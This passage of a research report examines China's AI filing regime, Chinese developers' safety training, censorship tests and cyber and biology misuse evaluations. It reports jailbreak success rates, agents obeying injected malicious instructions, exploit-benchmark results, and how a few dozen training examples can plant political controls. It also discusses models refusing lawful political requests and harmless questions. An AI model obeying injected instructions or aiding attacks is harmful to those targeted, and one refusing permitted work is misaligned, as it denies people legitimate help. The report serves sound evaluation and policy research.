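The CAC approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. In September and October it approved about two a day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and lower its cost to companies. Unless the CAC has added a lot of staff since then, it probably spends less time on each service than it did in 2024.

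These totals count services, not models. Apple, for instance, completed a filing in November 2026 that extended Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The CAC's latest announcement separately counts three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion, but has no separate count for models with public weights. DeepSeek is on the list, as Jernite and colleagues note, but a listing covers the service DeepSeek runs and does not identify a particular set of downloadable weights.

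### Delays, removals and penalties

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how many companies have failed or given up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed filing. Many of the others may never have applied, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305.

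An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first round for reasons the company never learned, then passed the second time after months of "guessing and adjusting". TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that companies can now pay to prepare their chatbots for the test.

Known penalties mostly involve companies that skipped the procedure. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) describes how a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services at the end of July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China. Dai's *DeepSeek and China’s AI Regulatory Landscape* lists much heavier sanctions for failing to file, up to loss of the business licence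 and criminal liability. But when Dai wrote in 2025, penalties against AI companies mainly concerned business qualifications and consumer protection.

Enforcement has since picked up. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Officials also had nine open-source datasets taken down. The 14,000 figure combines several kinds of violation and does not show how many products were unfiled.

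Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two more specific cases, which the CAC published in September 2026. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models without a security assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem. Regulators took a Sichuan company's chat and image-generation program offline because it neither labelled its output nor met the assessment rules. Neither company was among the four developers, and neither case concerned a release of weights.

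### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek's original paper on its R1 model, from January 2025, contains little about safety but reports a side effect of safety training. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for answers that were harmless as well as helpful. R1 then answered 63.7% of the questions correctly on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, compared with 68.0% for the company's earlier V3 model. DeepSeek attributed the drop to refusals and wrote that R1 would have scored above 70% without the safety training. Those refusals are trained into the weights, but DeepSeek did not list the questions R1 refused.

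*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., *Nature*, September 2025) gives a fuller account, describing a dataset of 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under DeepSeek's own guidelines. DeepSeek used the dataset to train a reward model, a second model that scored R1's answers during training and so pushed R1 towards safer output. The company then tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own, which covered 28 subjects in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems.

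DeepSeek's hosted service has a separate risk-control system that checks each exchange against a keyword list. If there is a match, the system sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with instructions for judging risk, and V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the answer. By DeepSeek's own assessment, R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding the risk-control system improved R1's results, most of all against jailbreaks. DeepSeek also warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its built-in protections.

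That evaluation is partly a result of the journal's peer review, during which DeepSeek added material on safety. The company linked a different document to regulation. On 1 September 2025, the day China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, it announced its compliance and published an explanation of how it trains its models. The explanation covers filtering harmful material from training data and using special safety data in later training.

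### What Alibaba discloses

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight classifiers, in September 2025. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the classifiers label a request or an answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, in 119 languages and dialects. The "controversial" label lets each customer decide how strict to be. One version judges complete texts, and another checks an answer token by token as the main model writes it, so a service can stop a bad answer partway through.

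Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, copyright and politically sensitive topics. Instructions for making weapons fall under violence, and hacking falls under non-violent illegal acts. Qwen3Guard therefore covers some misuse that China's national standard does not mention, though it may still miss a carefully disguised request for hacking advice.

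Qwen3Guard normally works as a service-level safeguard. Anyone can download it, but Qwen chat models do not include it, and people who download them have no obligation to run it. The Qwen team also used it to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. They had Qwen3Guard score the model's answers, rewarded safe and helpful ones, and penalised needless refusals. The resulting model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, has the safer behaviour in its weights. A company that has built a good filter can therefore turn it into a model-level safeguard at modest cost.

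The main Qwen3 report of May 2025 says much less about safety. It mentions that the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data by subject, educational value, safety and other attributes, and used the labels to choose the data mixture.

### What Moonshot and Zhipu disclose

Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes how the company trained safety behavior into the model's weights. Staff wrote starting prompts about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model then rewrote the prompts as role-play, fiction or academic questions, the model being trained answered them, and a judge model classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Moonshot also tested the finished model with Promptfoo, an American red-teaming tool, and compared it with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The report does not describe the filters around Moonshot's own service.

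Zhipu gave its fullest account of its safety work in a June 2024 paper, *ChatGLM*. Before training, the company removed pages from blacklisted websites and text containing sensitive keywords. It also checked the examples used in later training for safety. A red team kept looking for questions that led to unsafe answers, and human annotators rewrote those answers for use in further training. Zhipu evaluated the result on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories, including privacy, physical health and illegal activities. The test measures whether a model can recognise a safe answer, which is a lesser achievement than refusing a harmful request in conversation.

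Developers added newer measures during the CAC's 2026 campaign. Xinhua reports that Zhipu built a model to review text and other media, with extra checks for users who disguise their intentions over several turns of conversation. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known forbidden material. DeepSeek added software that looks for malicious samples in its training data.

| Developer | Measure | Where it sits | Developer's stated link to regulation |
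|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Safety rewards for R1 | Weights | None |
| DeepSeek | Keyword and V3 risk control | Service | None to filing |
| DeepSeek | Filtering and safety data in its 2025 explanation | Weights | Published with its notice on the labelling rules |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Service | None to filing |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Weights | None |
| Moonshot | Attack-and-judge training for K2 | Weights | None |
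| Zhipu | Data filtering, red team, rewritten answers | Weights | None to filing |

The table omits the measures from the campaign because the CAC, not the developers, linked them to regulation. Alibaba's and Zhipu's additions are part of the service, while DeepSeek's affects what goes into the weights.

### Does filing cause safety training?

None of these technical reports cites filing as the reason for safety training, so the evidence for a causal link is indirect. The strongest evidence is the lawyers' account of companies fine-tuning their models between rounds of official testing, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The test accounts without moderation give companies another reason to fine-tune. R1's refusals on Chinese factual questions also suggest a link, since a company concerned only with fraud and violence would have little reason to make its model refuse general knowledge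 questions. But clumsy safety training can also cause such refusals.

Timing is weaker evidence, because a Chinese company trying to catch up would probably have adopted safety training at about the same time without any pressure from the CAC. Zhipu's account appeared four months after the first detailed Chinese test requirements and almost a year after the Interim Measures. But OpenAI and Anthropic had described training models on human judgements of harm in 2022, and Meta published its safety training for Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month as the Measures. Moonshot's use of Promptfoo and DeepSeek's use of international benchmarks suggest that Chinese developers did copy foreign methods.

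The standard's 31 risks mostly don't appear in the developers' own lists, which suggests that filing didn't closely shape the training. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each use different categories, and the overlap on violence, discrimination and privacy would be expected in any safety list. Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics comes closest, but its definition centres on false information about governments, historical events and public figures, which is much narrower than the political risks in the standard. However, the companies may keep a separate list for the CAC and publish the one that foreign researchers expect.

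Compliance staff could be another link, because the people who write the test questions, label the answers and update the keyword lists could also produce examples for safety training. None of the four has reported how many people do this work or whether they work with the teams that train the models.

A company also has good reasons to stop at filters once it has satisfied the officials. It can change a filter the same day, while retraining takes computing power and may damage the model's other abilities, as R1's score suggests. Foreign business gives companies a separate reason to train models to refuse harmful requests. A bank in Singapore that pays for API access doesn't want a model that helps with fraud, whatever the CAC requires. Zhipu also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

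The evidence best fits a limited effect, in which filing gives developers a strong reason to train political refusals and approved answers into the model behind their public service, but a much weaker reason to train in anything else. Filing does not readily explain why Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits or why Alibaba removed attack-related data from Qwen4-Max, since the standard tests for neither. The CAC may be starting to care about such misuse. Its campaign report praised MiniMax, another Chinese developer, for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, but this too was a control on use of the service.

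Developers do not publish the versions they submitted or what they changed between rounds, so outsiders cannot measure the effect of filing on any one model. Outsiders could instead compare the four developers' models with those from Chinese research institutes that publish weights but have never offered a public service. If the institutes' models refused the same questions about as often, filing would probably not be the main cause of the refusals, unless the institutes had trained on data or models from companies that did file.

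## Tests of political censorship in the released models

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested the model for political controls the same month. CAISI asked it questions on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has an official line, then measured the share of the party's talking points that each answer agreed with. CAISI calls the average the "CCP alignment score". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the results in December 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

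A model can score 26% by repeating every talking point on about a quarter of the questions, or about a quarter of the talking points on every question, so the score is not the share of answers that were censored. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because the answers of a model with no political training would still match some of the talking points.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models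 Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives V3.1's scores as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights locally, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain the difference. CAISI later enlarged the question set, so its scores for Kimi K2 Thinking are not comparable with these.

CAISI's job includes assessing what the US government calls "adversary" AI, so tests by others are useful. University researchers have run several. They mostly agree that Chinese models treat these subjects differently, but they disagree with CAISI about how much the language matters.

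### Telling refusal, omission and official phrasing apart

Refusals are the easiest to count. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), searched for short answers containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a method that agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. But a refusal is not always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted as refusals some answers from models that did not know who the person was.

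To detect omissions, Pan and Xu listed the key facts that a full answer to each question would contain. For Gao Yu, the key facts were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. Models that gave such answers disputed the question, talked around it or made things up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

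Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another method compares the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for R1 through DeepSeek's official API. R1 seldom refused outright, but its answers often omitted material that appeared in its reasoning, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people.

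CAISI's score is meant to capture official phrasing. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found an unusually clear form of it in R1. They collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly but that three other models treated as harmless. On 97.3% of them, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. It explicitly refused only 2.7% of the questions, so a study that counted refusals alone would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

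Subtler guidance is harder to score. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, distinguishes "hard propaganda", which repeats government language, from "soft propaganda", which plays down criticism and dwells on good news. Colville, Yang and colleagues asked each question three times and judged the answers themselves. Their approach works well for finding examples of soft propaganda but cannot establish how common it is.

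### Chinese models compared with others

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. They had written the questions in June 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media.

When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even with refusals excluded. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models, but ChatGLM and Baichuan did no worse than the American models on this measure. Three of the four Chinese models dated from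 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that differed only in whether the place was China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Two AI reviewers classified the answers and closely matched human coders on a sample of 480.

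| Models tested in English | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the difference, since the activity was the same. But the American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although their developers had no Chinese regulator to satisfy. Perhaps they refused because the police might arrest the user.

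The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors removed posts that could bring people together but left much of the criticism online. The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone, although most of the models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests.

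Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence of a broader difference in how Chinese and American models handle harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for these requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance with only eight models. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

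The controls can also affect answers to questions that are not about China. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the country in question altogether.

### What the weights contain and what the service adds

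Most of these studies tested the models through an API, so they measured the weights and the provider's filters together. For example, Liu and colleagues counted a block by Alibaba's platform as a refusal by Qwen. They also found a gap between requests about China and requests about other places in two small open-weight models, but one was Meta's Llama, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of Chinese weights either.

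Naseh and colleagues found that R1 gives its stock replies when people run it on their own machines. They wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. For 66 of the subjects, R1 censored its answers to every question. The lowest censorship rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward. Together with CAISI's local tests, this is the best evidence that DeepSeek trained political controls into its models' weights or allowed them to enter through the training data.

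*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the filters around five hosted services, which work differently from the censorship in the models themselves. In March 2025, the researchers put 80 questions to the services in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and inspected the traffic between the service and the browser. They found that the services blocked both questions and answers. DeepSeek's site, for example, replaced the model's answer to "Who is the leader of China?" with an error message.

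Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, counting each language version as a separate question. Kimi's blocked 117, DeepSeek's 88, Qwen's 62 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. Blocks on the question itself were almost perfectly consistent across five attempts, while blocks on the answer were erratic, as expected when the model words its answer differently each time. Ablove and colleagues note that the open-weight versions lack this blocking system.

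*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tested models on questions about company reports, shows that such filters are closely tied to the provider's own service. Moonshot's API rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the same model answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through a third-party proxy. Eight concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. Six were about Nintendo and contained nothing political. Rejections were rare overall, but three DeepSeek models also rejected questions about Moutai, and GLM-5 rejected three questions, two of them probably because of the Hong Kong reference.

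Filters also complicate tests of Qwen. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Requests to Qwen3 Max returned error codes suggesting that a filter rejected the questions before they reached the model, so the study could not determine how the weights alone would have answered.

Colville and colleagues put the same questions to Kimi K2 Thinking on Hugging Face, without internet access, and to the chatbot version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web. The Hugging Face version followed the government line closely on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website version gave balanced answers to some of these questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch, but began answering others and then replaced the text with a refusal. The researchers connect those interruptions to a screening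 algorithm that Moonshot filed with the CAC in March 2024.

Moonshot's service was therefore freer in some ways and stricter in others than its weights. Colville and colleagues think web search made it freer by giving the model foreign sources. Their findings on the Hugging Face version seem to conflict with CAISI's low English score for the same model, most likely because they looked for propaganda on a few sensitive subjects while CAISI averaged over a wide range.

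### Differences between languages

The figures below come from NIST (Kimi K2 Thinking), TechRepublic (V3.1), Naseh and colleagues (R1), Ablove and colleagues (the two hosted services), and Liu and colleagues (the group of four). Each row measures something different, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model or service | What the test measured | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CCP alignment score | 7% | about 26% |
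| DeepSeek V3.1 | CCP alignment score | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, run locally | Questions suppressed, out of those it suppressed in English | 100% | 99.6% |
| Kimi, hosted service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 80 | 37 | 39 (simplified) |
| DeepSeek, hosted service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 80 | 28 | 30 (simplified) |
| Four Chinese models | Extra refusals when the request concerns China | 62 points | about 20 points |

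Only CAISI's tests show censorship concentrated in Chinese. R1's suppression rate in English was 100% because the researchers kept only the questions it had suppressed in English. The rate was 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The hosted filters were almost as active in English as in Chinese.

In the last row, the difference between the languages is reversed, partly because the Chinese models deflected more often in Chinese. They deflected in 2% of their English answers and 23% of their Chinese answers, where they often sent the user to official channels or hedged heavily. Counting deflections as failures to help narrows the difference but does not remove it. Liu and colleagues describe their coding of the Chinese answers as preliminary.

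Findings in other languages are also inconsistent. CAISI found little censorship in Arabic, but *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic. CEIAS found significant CCP framing in 24% of English answers and in more than twice that share of answers in another language. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model aggressively defended the government's conduct in Xinjiang when answering in English but cited Amnesty International's criticism in Thai and Hindi. A developer who wanted to censor only what mainland users read probably would not have produced this pattern.

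### Training data as an explanation

A model can repeat a government's views without anyone intending it. Chinese censors have removed a lot of writing about protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet, and state media produce much of what remains. A model trained on this text will have less information about those subjects and will repeat the official account more often. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that looked for the influence of Chinese media in CulturaX, a public dataset used to train models, and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents there. The effect may extend to American models, though Fortune notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them.

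*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it evaluated. Pan and Xu also found that every model they tested, including the American ones, refused more often in Chinese than in English. CAISI found that Kimi's controls are concentrated in Chinese, but this could be partly due to the text Moonshot trained on rather than a decision by the company to censor that language.

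Pan and Xu argue that training data cannot be the whole explanation, because each model's answers in Chinese and English differed much less than the answers of Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which weakens the idea that Chinese models refuse more in general or are less capable. This smaller gap is less useful as evidence against the training-data explanation, because censors have mainly removed material on sensitive subjects from the Chinese internet.

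R1's stock replies are harder to attribute to text from the web. Biased articles might teach a model to call Taiwan part of China, but they would not teach it to skip its normal reasoning before answering. V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1, suppressed answers to only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions, which suggests that later training added most of the controls. The true difference between R1 and V3 is probably smaller, because the researchers had selected questions that R1 failed. They also used V3 through Microsoft's Azure service instead of running it themselves.

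### Whether the controls have lasted after release

Political controls in a model's weights remain in every unmodified copy, and models built on it often keep some of them. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant to develop AI models, built one on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. In one answer, it said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Retraining is expensive, and a company that wants a better Japanese-language factory assistant has little reason to check its answers about Xinjiang.

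Controls have carried over less well through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, which suppressed at most 0.3% of the questions that R1 had suppressed. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The American company CTGT distilled it into a model for financial work and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about China. DeepSeek's model refused or whitewashed sensitive subjects, but CTGT's model did not inherit this behavior. CTGT tested only this pair of models and did not establish why the behavior failed to carry over.

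Part of the reason may be that developers distil models to pass on skill in mathematics, coding or finance, using examples that seldom touch on politics. When Naseh and colleagues added just 30 of R1's replies about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model suppressed answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also became more evasive on other sensitive subjects, while its mathematics and science scores held up. A developer can therefore install political controls with a few dozen examples, or acquire them by accident from another company's output.

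Outside companies have also published versions of the models without the controls. Naseh and colleagues found no stock replies or refusals in the version from Perplexity, an American search company. Official framing may last longer than refusals. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek's models advertised as uncensored still steered readers towards the government's view. So political controls have lasted mainly where nobody had a reason to remove them. These results don't show how well refusals to help with cyberattacks or weapons would hold up.

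### Regulation as a cause

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's controls were concentrated in Chinese, as one would expect from rules meant to protect the public in mainland China. But training data would produce the same pattern, and most of the other tests did not find it. Strong controls in English are also consistent with regulation. A company that trains one model for every market may not have tried to limit the controls to Chinese, and China's national standard includes no test that would penalise it for censoring foreigners.

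The form of the controls is better evidence. Because the standard limits wrongful refusals, even on China's political system, a developer aiming to pass would train the model to give approved answers and refuse only in the worst cases. R1, released in January 2025, almost a year after the first version of the standard's tests, behaved much like this. Of the questions it suppressed, it gave stock replies to 97% and refused 3%. Deflection is more common in Chinese, which could have the same cause, though Liu and colleagues did not test for it.

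Timing is weaker evidence that regulation caused the censorship. The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM's developer, Zhipu, was founded by academics, who may have cared less about political risk than a consumer internet company would. Pan and Xu say their study does not show that regulation was the cause.

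Even before there were rules for chatbots, older laws made Chinese companies answerable for what appeared on their platforms, which also gave them reason to avoid political trouble. Engineers may have trained in more caution than any regulator asked for, which would explain why the models refuse criticism that social media censors often allow. Tests of finished models cannot separate these pressures, which all come from the same political system. The rules on generative AI probably account for some of the official phrasing trained into the models, and almost certainly for much of the filtering on the hosted services, which is not included in the download.

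## Tests of refusal to help with cyberattacks and weapons

In September 2025, CAISI found clear political controls and very weak misuse safeguards in the same DeepSeek weights. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had inserted into their tasks.

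Evaluators have since tested newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Some refuse far more often, but the size of the improvement depends on how the tester words the request and whether filters are running.

### Stated malice and ordinary-looking work

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards in July 2026 with two sets of tasks and got opposite results.

The first was a private set of 30 requests for help with offensive cyber work, such as planning an attack or sabotaging a system. Each request was a single message that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI included the purpose because defenders do many of the same things for good reasons. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI used the most effective public jailbreak it had found for the model. The jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, so the user often gained little even when it worked.

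The other tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI ran 10 of these tasks. It counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

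GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore seem to react more to stated intent than to the work requested. They stop careless or naive users, but an attacker need not state a motive. Refusing all exploit development would also hurt defenders, who build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. Zhipu may have decided that its paying programmers need this help. The lack of refusals in 10 tasks raises concern about misuse, but it does not show that Zhipu tried to prevent such work and failed.

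A developer who followed China's national standard literally would probably also produce this pattern. But refusals elsewhere seem to depend on wording too. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, found that the agents refused mostly in response to alarming cues in the prompt and showed little sign of analysing the actual biological risk. So the standard is only one possible explanation for GLM-5.2's behaviour.

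The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, had a similar experience with exploit work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but too inconsistently to hinder the testing.

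### Kimi K3 and the importance of capability

How much harm a missing refusal can do depends on what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
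| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76% and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the institutes. The institutes switched off the American models' filters for this comparison to measure ability. Small differences in the ExploitBench row mean little, since CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier that month.

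The simulated attack targets a company network of about 20 machines, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, whereas the best American models completed it in six or seven. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder.

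Neither Kimi K3's safeguards nor any filters running during the tests stopped it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The institutes gave no refusal rate, and they ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 might handle openly malicious requests as well as GLM-5.2 does.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's cyber scores may be weaker because Moonshot trained it on answers from an Anthropic model. Those answers would contain few good exploits, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber help. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. If so, filters on an American service left a Chinese open-weight model with less knowledge of exploits. But a simpler explanation, that exploit development is hard and Moonshot was behind, fits the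 scores equally well. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3, and the institutes did not investigate the cause.

The gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks is temporary. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Moonshot deliberately reduced the ability of K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to write exploits.

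### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, though it complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

A larger test supports that ranking and gives more exact numbers. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 398 risky biology prompts written by specialists with doctorates. Of the prompts, 249 covered a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, and 149 covered research that is useful to science but open to misuse. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and counted an answer as a refusal only if it withheld the substance of what the user wanted. An answer that gave the substance with warnings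 counted as help.

| Model | Risky prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% in May 2026, 52.3% in July |
| GPT-oss-120B (OpenAI, open-weight) | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | Between 30% and 50% |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Below 30% |
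| Gemini 2.5 models (Google) | About 9 to 12% |
| Three Mistral models (France) | 9.1 to 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% |

The researchers also asked the models 144 harmless biology questions, and most answered more than 98% of them. The models that rarely refused risky prompts also refused very few harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on risky prompts, answered only 76% of the harmless questions.

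Models from outside China also showed weak biology safeguards in these tests. Mistral's models and Google's older ones refused less often than GLM-5.2, and Meta's Llama was in the same range as Kimi K2.6. The best-protected closed models differed more clearly from all the others than Chinese models did from non-Chinese ones. The best open-weight model from any country, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, refused fewer than half of the risky prompts.

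Newer Chinese models refuse more than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but its weights are still in circulation. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and when Marshall and colleagues combined it with five other models, they got answers to only nine more. If GLM-5.2 refuses a request, a user can turn to an older, more permissive model, though the answers may be worse.

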